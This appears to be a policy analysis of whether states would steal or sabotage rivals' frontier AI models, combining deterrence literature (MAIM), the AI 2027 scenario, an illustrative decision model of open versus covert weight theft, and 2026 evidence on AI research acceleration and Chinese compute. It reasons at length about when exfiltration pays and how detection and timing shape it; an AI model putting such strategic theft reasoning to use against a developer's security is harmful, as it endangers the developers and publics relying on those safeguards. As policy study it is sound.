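*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) starts from the same high stakes. A state that had superintelligence to itself might be able to dominate every other state, and if it lost control of the system, everyone might die. The paper argues that rivals would sabotage the project before either could happen, and that no government would dare to race because every government could foresee this. It calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

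Their list of what a worried state might do runs from spying to war.

| Step | What the state does | Does it want to stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Collects information about the rival's project | Yes |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly damages the project | Yes |
| Overt cyberattacks | Openly disrupts the project by computer | No |
| Kinetic attacks | Physically attacks the data centres | No |
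| Broader hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets outside AI | No |

A diagram in *Superintelligence Strategy* lists stolen model weights under covert sabotage. This is odd, since the victim of a theft still has a working model. A commenter on a critique of the paper defended the placement by calling theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" because it reduces the gap between the two states. If the gap is what makes a rival dangerous, a state can close it by slowing the leader down or by catching up. But the diagram covers only secret theft, so an open theft like that of Agent-2 doesn't fit any of the five steps.

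Visibility matters in this theory mainly because a state has to know what its rival is building. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for both governments to understand that each can see and disable the other's projects. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) likewise argues that stability depends on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

This leads to very different advice about security. Aschenbrenner wanted data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Hendrycks and colleagues considered it implausible that a company could keep a superpower out. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, went further and suggested that people who favour MAIM should oppose SL5, because weaker security would let rivals see what was happening and, if they wanted to stop it, use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

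Spies who can watch a project may also be able to steal its model. An upload limit could slow the copying of the weights without slowing a spy's short report on what the model can do. MAIM therefore requires the United States to give up some of the secrecy that Aschenbrenner wanted, but not to leave its weights easy to steal.

### Why steal instead of sabotaging

A state that doesn't mind being detected could either steal a model or sabotage the data centre that holds it. According to the Gladstone AI study that Perrigo described, thieves could steal models from today's best AI data centres, and relatively cheap attacks could disable the same sites for months. The study described even the most advanced sites under construction as probably vulnerable to both.

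The main argument for stealing is that sabotage only delays the leader. Suppose the leader does five months' worth of ordinary algorithmic research every month and its rival does two. By Dean's estimates, these are roughly the speeds OpenBrain and DeepCent would have had in April 2027 without the theft. If sabotage stops the leader for two months, the rival closes the gap by four months' worth of research. Once the leader restarts, it gains three months' worth on the rival every month, so the gap returns to its old size after about 40 days.

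In general, if *L* and *C* are the research speeds of the leader and its rival, and the shutdown lasts *d* months, the leader needs

*d* × *C* / (*L* − *C*)

months after restarting to restore the gap. A slow rival gets little from sabotage because it can't do much with the time. With a copy of Agent-2, DeepCent's speed rises to 4. It starts with a much better model, and OpenBrain then pulls away by only one month's worth of research every month.

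The formula also shows why a state might do both. If DeepCent stole Agent-2 and somebody then shut OpenBrain down for two months, DeepCent would catch up by eight months of research, and OpenBrain would need another eight months after the shutdown to restore the gap. By August 2027, however, the speeds are 25 and 10, and OpenBrain would again need only 40 days to recover from the same shutdown after it ended. These calculations are rough because they hold the speeds constant and ignore any chips that the sabotage destroys.

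Combining theft with sabotage is difficult in practice. A company that discovers a theft closes its external connections, which makes cyberattacks harder. If the state begins with sabotage, it alerts the company before it has stolen the weights. A state that hopes to steal the next model too would also prefer the company to keep working.

The best argument for sabotage over theft is that a state needs computing power to use a stolen model, but needs none to benefit from a rival's delay. Delaney noted that China might be unable to compete even with the same models as the United States, because it has fewer chips. Aschenbrenner saw this as less of a problem, because China had built about as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. On that view, China could eventually build larger data centres than the Americans and would lack only the model, which it could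 steal. In *AI 2027*, China doesn't get the chips in time, and DeepCent falls behind again within months.

Russia is an even clearer case. Delaney thought it might have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. By this reasoning, Russia in *AI 2027* should have tried to damage OpenBrain's data centres instead of stealing Agent-2.

The choice between stealing and sabotaging also depends on what the state fears. A copy of the model helps if the fear is American domination, because it narrows the gap. A state that fears the Americans will lose control of their AI would want to stop the research. Stealing the model wouldn't do that, and may make matters worse by giving the Americans another reason to hurry. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that even America's allies would be gravely concerned about fully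 automated AI research because of the risk of losing control.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, American cyberattacks on North Korea's, and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War as examples of states sabotaging a rival's dangerous technology. But the United States already had nuclear weapons when it attacked the Iranian and North Korean programmes, and the Allies turned out to be well ahead of Germany, so they had little to gain by stealing the other side's work. In the scenarios, China is behind and would gain a great deal by copying the leader's work. *AI 2027* fits the historical pattern, since the country that is behind steals and the leader retaliates with sabotage.

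Sabotage would probably also bring harsher punishment than theft. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney pointed out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. They thought China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Theft destroys nothing and kills nobody, so a president would find it much harder to justify an armed response. The thief also keeps the copy whatever the punishment, while the victim of sabotage can rebuild.

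### Does sabotage have to be seen?

Most published criticism of MAIM concerns whether threats of sabotage would deter anyone. Some also bears on how willing a state would be to reveal its capabilities or intentions.

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a country under attack knows whom to retaliate against. Wildeford and Delaney argued that MAIM lacks this feature, since attacks involving AI could be very difficult to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution or retaliation. They argued that a state sabotages a project because the project is dangerous, and that the threat of sabotage gives a developer a reason to hold back even if it doesn't know who would carry it out.

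This answer works for the general threat, but Hendrycks and Khoja also wanted early attacks to warn a rival that it had crossed a line. If a company mistakes sabotage for a technical fault, it doesn't get the warning. If it recognises the sabotage but can't tell who was responsible, its government doesn't know whom to negotiate with. A state that uses sabotage as a warning therefore needs the victim to detect it, and usually to attribute it as well. A thief tolerates detection but gains nothing from it, so it has more freedom to hide whatever is easy to hide.

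*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether sabotage would achieve enough to be worth the danger. Developers can restore the last good version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, including one based on *AI 2027*, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued developing AI more slowly. *Refining MAIM* concluded that a state would have to threaten targets outside AI to deter a determined rival, which would make war more likely.

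Exercises are weak evidence about how much damage a real attack would do, as MIRI acknowledged. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it forces the rival to spend money on protection, and a rival that carries on regardless has made its intentions clear. They also noted that frontier AI depends on huge data centres, which give off too much heat to put underground easily. But if a state can expect only delay from sabotage, and has the chips to use a stolen model, an open attack looks like a worse option than an open theft.

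A state also has to decide when to attack. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments could miss a rival's breakthrough, or mistake normal work for a threat and sabotage it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also doubted that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify an attack, and saw no obvious threshold for one. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that the threshold could be automated AI research by a huge fleet of AIs, and that threats can deter without precise limits. They thought superintelligence would take months or years to follow, leaving time to act. Another critic thought it might take only days or weeks.

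A state that steals the weights too early may waste its best chance, but that matters less than the needless war it might start by bombing a data centre too early. Testing the stolen copy would also show how capable the rival's model was at the time of the theft, far more reliably than spies' reports.

Delaney tried to put numbers on the argument for MAIM, taking China as the attacker.

| Step in the argument | Delaney's estimate |
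|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

Multiplying just the top two gives a 42% chance of sabotage serious enough to cause a six-month delay. This estimate is one person's judgement and covers all kinds of sabotage, from cyberattacks to nuclear strikes, with no separate probability for theft. But Delaney listed theft among the reasons China might not attack. If China could keep stealing weights "deep into the intelligence explosion", the United States might never get far enough ahead to threaten it.

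### If theft becomes impossible

Theft could therefore make sabotage less likely by giving a state that is falling behind a less drastic option. Wildeford and Delaney thought that China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, and saw this as a reason to doubt that superintelligence would let one country dominate the world. Hendrycks and Khoja warned that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' projects or "stealing their best models".

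Better security could bring this about. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that better surveillance and stronger defences may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If cyberattacks also stopped working, states could only threaten missile strikes, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. The same defences would presumably stop most thefts. Aschenbrenner's proposal to lock down the laboratories could then provoke the last-ditch military attack he also feared, unless China accepted a deal first.

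This isn't a conclusive argument for leaving weights unprotected. Criminals and terrorists could steal them too, and a theft by China would shorten the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to use to work on safety. China might also accept being behind if it believed the United States would not use its advantage to overthrow the Chinese government, though Delaney doubted that the United States could make a binding promise not to.

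Some of MAIM's critics would rather make sabotage less effective. Mazarr proposed mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise wanted to deter conflict by making the AI industry better able to withstand attacks. A country whose AI projects can survive sabotage has less reason to panic, and its rivals have less reason to attack. But resilience alone doesn't prevent copying. If a company spreads a model over many data centres so that no single attack can stop it, each site holds weights that a thief could take.

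## When accepting detection is the better choice

A state stealing a rival's model can act quickly and expect the victim to notice, or act slowly and hope to stay hidden. The table compares how the main published accounts treat this choice.

| Account | What the thief takes | Does the thief expect detection? | When the victim notices | What the victim does | What the thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
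| RAND, 2024 | Weights of any frontier model | No, except perhaps in an armed raid | Not covered | Not covered | A finished model without the cost of training it |
| *Situational Awareness* | Weights of a model that can automate AI research | Unclear | Not covered | Not covered | An end to the American lead |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Weights, as a form of covert sabotage | No | Not covered | Not covered | A smaller gap |
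| *AI 2027* | Agent-2 | Yes | During the transfer | Tightens security and launches cyberattacks | Its lag falls from six months to two |
| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | Agent-4, after an earlier theft of Agent-2 | Probably | Never, but it notices the effects after about a month | Moves computing power to another company | The lead by early November |

Only the last two accounts describe thieves prepared for the victim to notice, and both come from the same group of forecasters. Because the idea rests mostly on one team's reasoning, it is worth checking whether it holds under other assumptions.

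### A simple model

The model below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented for illustration. It compares an open theft, in which the planners accept detection, with a covert theft and with doing nothing.

Let *V* be the value of the weights to the state today. After *t* months they are worth only

*V* × exp(−*t*/*k*),

where *k* measures how long a model stays valuable. After *k* months, about 37% of the value is left. Let *X* be the full cost of being detected, including both retaliation and the access that the state loses. Setting *V* = 100 makes *X* a percentage of what the model is worth.

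Suppose that both kinds of theft have a 60% chance of success. There is no track record to take this figure from, since according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. The open theft takes hours, so the copy has its full value, but the state always pays *X*. The covert theft takes six months, and the victim has a 30% chance of detecting it. The expected results are:

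Open theft: 0.6 × 100 − *X* = 60 − *X*

Covert theft: 0.6 × 100 × exp(−6/*k*) − 0.3*X*

Doing nothing: 0

If models go out of date quickly, with *k* = 4 months, only 22% of the value is left after six months. The covert theft is then worth 13.4 − 0.3*X*. The open theft is better than the covert one if

60 − *X* > 13.4 − 0.3*X*,

which means 46.6 > 0.7*X*, or *X* below about 67. But the open theft also has to be better than doing nothing, which requires *X* below 60. So for any *X* below 60, the open theft is the best of the three choices. Above 60 the state should do nothing, because the covert theft already stopped being worthwhile at an *X* of about 45.

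If models stay valuable for much longer, with *k* = 24 months, 78% of the value is left after six months. The covert theft is then worth 46.7 − 0.3*X*, and the open theft is worth more only if 0.7*X* < 13.3, which means *X* is below about 19. For *X* between about 19 and 156, covert theft is the better choice.

The chances of success and detection are the same in both cases, but the model loses its value at different speeds. For that reason alone, a state facing a penalty worth 40% of the model's value does better to steal openly in the first case and covertly in the second.

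Hiding is also never the best choice when *k* is low enough. A covert thief gets only a share of the gain, because the model has aged, and faces only a share of the expected penalty, because the victim may not notice. If the share of the gain is smaller than the share of the penalty, covert theft is always worse than at least one of the alternatives, open theft or doing nothing. With a 30% chance of detection, this happens when *k* is less than about five months.

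### How fast a model loses its value

*AI 2027* implies a very short *k*. As a rough estimate, dividing Agent-2's research multiplier of 3 by OpenBrain's multiplier at the time gives 100% in February, when China steals the model, 30% in June and 12% in August. This corresponds to a *k* of about three months. At that rate, a covert theft lasting six months would yield only 8 before any penalty, compared with 60 for the open theft. This probably exaggerates the loss, since DeepCent keeps improving its copy.

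Ordinary progress gives a longer *k*. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case where companies put additional computing power into running their models instead of training them. The value of stealing the weights is then what the thief saves by not training a model of that level, which falls to about a quarter each year as algorithms and chips improve. It therefore halves every six months, and *k* is about 8.7 months. The covert theft is worth 30 − 0.3*X*, and the open theft is the best choice for any *X* below about 43.

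The fourfold figure measures what it would cost to replace the model. In a race, a model's strategic value can fall faster than its replacement cost, because that value depends on how the model compares with the leader's newest one. It can also fall suddenly. Banerjee pointed out that frontier weights aren't worth much extra if models that anyone can download are only a couple of months behind. A state that expects to download an equally good model that soon has little reason to risk sanctions by stealing one.

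Policy could have a similar effect. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo et al.) recommends an international deal that makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. If a state could build a comparable model itself, *V* would be small from the start and neither kind of theft would be worth much.

The six-month duration matters as much as *k*, because the value lost depends only on the ratio between them. A covert theft that takes one month when *k* is 4 loses as much value as one that takes six months when *k* is 24. How long a covert theft takes depends partly on the model's normal traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) lists the predictability of that traffic as one of the defender's advantages and its volume as the attacker's main advantage, so a covert theft of a busy model could be quicker.

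The next table shows the highest *X* at which the open theft is still the best choice when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | *k* = 4 months | *k* = 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 19 |
| Covert theft has a 10% chance of detection | 52 | 15 |
| Covert theft has a 47% chance of detection | 60 | 25 |
| Covert theft takes one month | 19 | 3.5 |
| The victim interrupts half of the open thefts that would have succeeded | 24 | Never the best choice |
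| The model is worth half as much | 30 | 9 |

The chance of detecting the covert theft makes little difference. Raising it from 10% to 47%, the figure from the January 2025 poll, moves the limit by 8 points in one column and 10 in the other. Shortening the covert theft to one month has a much larger effect. Fast obsolescence therefore favours the open theft only if the covert one takes a long time. A state with well-placed spies, who could get the weights out quietly in a few weeks, should usually steal them covertly even when models go out of date quickly.

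### Does the thief have only one chance?

*X* includes the access that a state loses when the victim discovers it, and that access can be worth more than the stolen model. Suppose that by staying hidden, a state could covertly steal two more new models over the following year, each worth 100 at release. With *k* = 4, the two thefts would together be worth about 27. The state expects 60 from the open theft, so giving up these chances would still make sense if the harm from retaliation were less than 33. With *k* = 24, the two thefts would be worth 93, so the open theft would be a mistake even without retaliation.

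Fast obsolescence therefore favors the open theft, because it reduces both the value of the covert theft and what the state gives up by losing access. However, Banerjee noted that anyone able to steal a company's weights has probably stolen many of its algorithmic secrets too. A state that gets most of its benefit from such secrets has more to lose than the figure of 27 reflects.

All of this assumes that a state loses access once its theft is detected. Banerjee said tighter security might leave attackers with only "one chance" when making the point that a model may not be worth stealing if it doesn't speed up AI research. An attacker with a single chance shouldn't use it on an ordinary chatbot. But Banerjee also doubted that detection would end the state's access, since companies may want to shut the thief out and still fail.

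Axelrod and Iliev described cases that support both sides. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after a collision near disputed islands. China, which controlled 97% of the world's exports of rare earths, abruptly stopped exporting them. Japan, which bought half of that supply and needed it for electronics and cars, released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside China so that China could never threaten them in the same way again. Axelrod and Iliev concluded that China had wasted a powerful tool on a minor dispute, though they admitted that second-guessing a government is always problematic.

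The example looks less conclusive now than it did in 2014. When China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, manufacturers in many countries still depended on them, even though the victims had seen the danger and had 15 years to act on it.

Chinese cyber espionage is a closer comparison. According to Axelrod and Iliev, vigilant targets often discovered it, and it caused so much hostility that it became a major issue between Washington and Beijing. It continued anyway because many targets hadn't kept their defences up to date. They cited a study in which about 30% of publicly known software flaws were still unrepaired after a month. But the targets were thousands of organisations of all kinds. A leading AI company that had just lost its best model would have one main thing to protect and would probably have the government's help.

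A detected theft is more likely to close one route into the company than all of them. If an employee helped the thieves, the company can dismiss that person and check the others, but that won't fix a flaw in its equipment. A state with several independent routes might keep some of them. It would literally have "one chance" only if the company responded with a measure that hinders every remote thief, such as an upload limit.

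A state has more reason to accept detection when it may lose its access anyway. If the victim is about to tighten its security for its own reasons, a state that steals openly gives up access that it would soon have lost. In the example with *k* = 4, a 50% chance of losing access anyway cuts the value of what the state gives up from 27 to about 13. Having only one chance is sometimes treated as a reason to accept detection, but in the model it is a reason against doing so, because it makes *X* larger.

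### Stealing now or waiting for a better model

A state with one chance also has to decide when to use it, as Chinese leaders do in *AI 2027*. Early Agent-1 gives a multiplier of 1.5, so it adds 0.5 to the normal speed of research. Agent-2 gives a multiplier of 3 and adds 2. If *q* is the chance that the theft will still be possible when Agent-2 arrives, waiting pays if

2*q* > 0.5,

or if *q* is more than 25%. A state could think it more likely than not that OpenBrain would shut it out, and still be right to wait.

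The answer changes if the state can steal a later version of Agent-1. By January 2027 the latest version doubles the speed of research, which adds 1 to the research multiplier, so *q* has to be more than 50%. But DeepCent's own models also speed up its research, and Dean estimated their multiplier at 1.5 in December 2026. Relative to that, the later Agent-1 adds only 0.5 and Agent-2 adds 1.5, which lowers the threshold to 33%.

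These calculations leave out the extra months of use that a state gets by stealing early. Suppose it could steal early Agent-1 in July 2026 or Agent-2 in February 2027, and either would be useful until August 2027. Agent-1 would give it 13 months at an extra 0.5, or 6.5 months' worth of additional research. Agent-2 would give it six months at an extra 2, or 12 months' worth. Waiting is then better only if *q* is more than 54%. If both models stayed useful until February 2028, the threshold would be 40%. This calculation slightly overstates the value of the early theft, because DeepCent reaches a multiplier of 1.5 by itself in December and early Agent-1 then adds nothing. But it also ignores that research done in 2026 can lead to better Chinese models in 2027.

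A second chance would also count against waiting. If a state that steals early Agent-1 still has a 20% chance of stealing Agent-2 later, its expected gain from acting now rises from 0.5 to

0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.8,

and the threshold rises from 25% to 40%. The penalty has the opposite effect. A state that waits and loses its chance at least avoids paying *X*, so a high *X* makes waiting more attractive.

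Axelrod and Iliev's model covers the same problem when future stakes are uncertain. Each year a die roll sets how much the owner of a cyber resource can gain by using it. The owner knows this year's number but not next year's, and values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain today. Persistence is the chance that a resource left unused this year will still work next year. Stealth is the same chance for a resource that is used, and it is zero for an open theft that ends all access.

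With a persistence of 80%, their formula implies that the owner of such a resource should use it on a roll of 3 or more. If the six faces are instead worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner should wait for one of the top two, because rare but very high stakes justify waiting. With an ordinary die and a persistence of only 30%, the owner should use the resource immediately, whatever the roll.

Model improvements are much more predictable than dice rolls. A state with spies in OpenBrain knows roughly when the next model will arrive and how good it should be, so it has more reason to wait than the owner in the example. It is less able to predict how long its access will last. Russia "waited too long" in *AI 2027*, and nothing in the story suggests that it knew this beforehand.

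Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* responds to Axelrod and Iliev with a model that has fewer hard-to-measure quantities. Measurement is just as difficult in the illustration above. Chinese planners could estimate a file's size quite well, but *q* and *X* depend on decisions that American officials haven't made yet.

### Interruption and second attempts

The open theft is much more sensitive to interruption than to the penalty. With *k* = 4 and *X* = 20, the open theft is worth 40 and the covert theft 7.4. If the victim interrupts the open theft half the time, its chance of success falls from 60% to 30% and its value from 40 to 10, because the state incurs the penalty whether or not the theft succeeds. If the chance of success falls below about 27%, the covert theft becomes the better choice.

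If a company met Dean's standard of a 95% chance of stopping a theft, the open thief would have a 5% chance of success. The theft would then be worth 5 − *X*, so even a trivial penalty would rule it out. However, Dean's standard covers only thefts that take less than two months. A covert theft lasting six months might still work, so a company that concentrates on stopping fast thefts may push a determined state back towards slow, covert theft.

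The model gives both thefts the same 60% chance, which may be too high for a hurried theft. Axelrod and Iliev described an Iranian cyberattack on the oil company Saudi Aramco in which speed seems to have mattered more than stealth. The attack spread to 30,000 workstations, but the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Mistakes in the program suggested that the attackers had prepared it hastily, and it never reached the most important systems, which were on isolated networks. On the other hand, a covert theft gives the victim six months to repair a flaw or move an employee to another job, perhaps without ever suspecting a theft. It's not obvious which risk is greater.

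Speed is more valuable if the thief can try again after a failure. Suppose a state whose open theft fails gets another attempt a month later, with the same 60% chance and no further penalty. With *k* = 4, the second attempt adds about 19 to the expected gain, so the open theft is worth trying up to an *X* of 79. A second covert attempt, started after six months, adds only about 1, because the model is a year old by the time that attempt finishes. However, an alarmed company would probably be harder to rob a month later, and a second open attempt with only a 10% chance would add about 3.

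### Misjudged values and cautious leaders

Planners can also misjudge how quickly the stolen model will go out of date. Suppose that *X* is 40 and they expect the model to have a short useful life, with *k* = 4. They choose the open theft, which is worth 20. If *k* is really 24, a covert theft would have been worth almost 35. The opposite mistake is slightly worse. Planners who wrongly believe that the model will last choose the covert theft and get 1.4 instead of 20.

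Overestimating *V* is more dangerous because it can turn a gain into a loss. If the model is worth only 50 to the state, the state gains 30 from the open theft and loses 40. A country that is short of chips could easily make this mistake. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that running a stolen model as widely as companies run their leading models could cost far more than training it did. The country's leaders may therefore overestimate how much they can do with the model, even if their spies have correctly judged how good it is.

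Cautious leaders might count every penalty double. This has the same effect as halving the model's value, so with *k* = 4 the open theft makes sense only for an *X* below 30. They would also look beyond the most likely response. In *AI 2027*, retaliation does little immediate damage, which might correspond to an *X* of 10. But suppose that there is also a 5% chance that the theft leads to a war costing 1,000, or ten times what the model is worth. The average penalty is then

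0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 59.5,

and practically nothing is left of the expected gain of 60. A covert theft doesn't solve the problem, because at *k* = 4 it is worth less than nothing at that penalty. A leader who believed that falling behind would mean foreign domination might still order the open theft, because the copy would then be worth far more than 100. At a value of 200, the state would expect to gain about 60 even after allowing for the risk of war.

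## How the assumptions compare with the evidence of 2025 and 2026

No state is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed no confirmed case up to December 2025, and in early 2026 American companies and officials accused Chinese companies of distillation, not weight theft. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, mentions that in 2023 intruders compromised OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of its AI designs, and that in 2024 prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. There is no public evidence that either incident gave a state a finished model.

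This absence is better evidence against open thefts than against secret ones. A company might never discover a theft by patient spies, but if it noticed terabytes of data leaving, many of its engineers and probably the government would also know, and the news would be hard to contain. Thefts like that of Agent-2 have therefore probably not happened yet. States may have held back because they feared the consequences, because they couldn't carry out such a theft, or because no model was worth the trouble. Evidence from late 2026 makes the last explanation much less convincing than it was a year earlier.

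### Whether a stolen model would speed up research

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

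METR's figure covers all AI progress, but the multipliers in *AI 2027* cover only algorithmic research, about half of the total, so a multiplier of *m* makes overall progress (*m* + 1)/2 times as fast. If the overall pace is *s* times the old one, and AI causes 80% of the increase, then

*m* = 1 + 1.6 × (*s* − 1).

The table applies this formula to several of METR's estimates. It assumes the same 80% throughout, although METR called that number very uncertain.

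| METR's estimate | Overall pace, *s* | Implied multiplier, *m* | Comparable model in *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 | 1.2 | Weaker than early Agent-1 (1.5) |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.6 | Early Agent-1 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 2.4 | Between late Agent-1 (2) and Agent-2 (3) |
| Top of the 95% confidence interval | 2.8 | 3.9 | Stronger than Agent-2 |

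On the main estimate, Anthropic's best internal models were approaching the usefulness of the model that China steals in the scenario, about three months before the fictional theft. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attributed a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI, which agrees with the table's main estimate, but calculated that this put reality even further ahead of *AI 2027*, by five months. They belong to the group that wrote the scenario, but they had not expected this result. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%.

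A doubling of overall progress requires a much larger increase in the work that researchers get done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple formula in which the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√(labour × computing power for experiments).

If the chips stay the same, tripling the speed takes nine times as much labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimated that Anthropic would have needed a four- to ninefold increase at the start. The figure today is perhaps tenfold, because the easier improvements are gone. Anthropic's staff informally estimated about twelvefold.

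These are large effects, but the evidence for them has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, because it could have helped other developers. The public estimate relies on benchmarks that are close to saturation, and Bot Mutiny adds that METR was unsure how well the results apply to real-world work. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, so Anthropic may be unusual or its earlier figures may have been too low. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the finding but noted that public models alone could be read as showing no general acceleration. The change becomes clear only when the internal models are included.

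A state would want to steal AI companies' internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. One of them, a research version of Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, among the most famous problems in mathematics. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain similarly sells Agent-1 and keeps Agent-2 to itself.

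How much a thief would gain also depends on how good its own models are. If Chinese companies are roughly half a year behind, they may now get about as much help from AI as Anthropic did in the spring. In one version of their model, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI multiplied the overall speed of progress by 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. A Chinese company that moved from the lower figure to the higher one would speed up its overall progress by about 40% and its algorithmic research by about 70% (from a multiplier of 1.4 to 2.4). In *AI 2027*, the stolen model at least doubles the speed of DeepCent's algorithmic research. The gain from theft in late 2026 is therefore smaller than in the story, though that may soon change.

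Even this probably overstates what the weights alone would bring. METR measured a company that had its own tools and data, and experienced staff who had built their work around these models. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although researchers saw "signs of life". A thief would need good researchers of its own and some time to reorganise their work. Chinese companies have good researchers, so the need to reorganise might delay the benefit more than reduce it.

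In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders need spies to learn what Agent-2 can do. Now that the assessment is public, anyone, including foreign governments, can read that Anthropic's internal models greatly accelerate research, even if the details are secret. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, so the models may have been worth stealing some months before the public knew.

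### How quickly a copy would go out of date

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

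At that rate, the best models can handle tasks more than three times as long after six months. If a stolen model's value fell in proportion to its time horizon relative to the frontier, the value would halve every 3.6 months, which gives

*k* = 3.6 / ln 2 ≈ 5.2 months

in the decision model above. The earlier estimate of 8.7 months, from the cost of replacing a model at the ordinary rate of progress, points in the same direction. If that cost now fell twice as fast, *k* would be about 4.3 months.

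With *k* at 5.2 months, an open theft is worth more than a six-month covert one as long as the penalty is below about 59% of the model's value. That supports the reasoning in *AI 2027*. But if a covert theft took only a month, that threshold would fall to about 15%. Time horizon is also only a rough guide to a stolen model's value, and Kinniment and colleagues warned that capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

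Estimates of China's lag are close to the six months in *AI 2027*. Chinese models have been about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The Cipher Brief gave a range of seven to ten months, apparently in 2025. In April 2026, the Associated Press described China as narrowing the gap in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, published by PBS.

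An average gap of seven months over several years doesn't show how large the gap was at the end of 2026. If the average compares published models, it also understates the gap that matters for theft, because the American companies' best models are unreleased. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a company seven months ahead has models that can handle tasks almost four times as long.

Forecasts for 2027 increase the pressure to act soon. All the contributors to the update by Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They warned that China would probably be able to steal the training recipe for such a system "and maybe even the model weights". They therefore considered theft of the recipe more likely than theft of the weights, which is the central event of their own scenario.

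If Chinese leaders believed this forecast, they might still wait to steal a model, since one that can replace researchers would be worth far more than one that only helps them. The forecast could also be wrong, or the companies could stop training new models. Mills reported that some insiders wanted them to stop, and that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. A long pause would keep a stolen copy close to the frontier for longer and remove much of the reason to hurry.

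### Whether China has the chips to use it

Chinese computing power fits the scenario least well. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimated the power of its AI buildings from their cooling equipment, then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips. The site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type in operation. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000.

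Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Cottier and Bye expected Horinger to remain far behind it until at least 2028. They searched widely for larger Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

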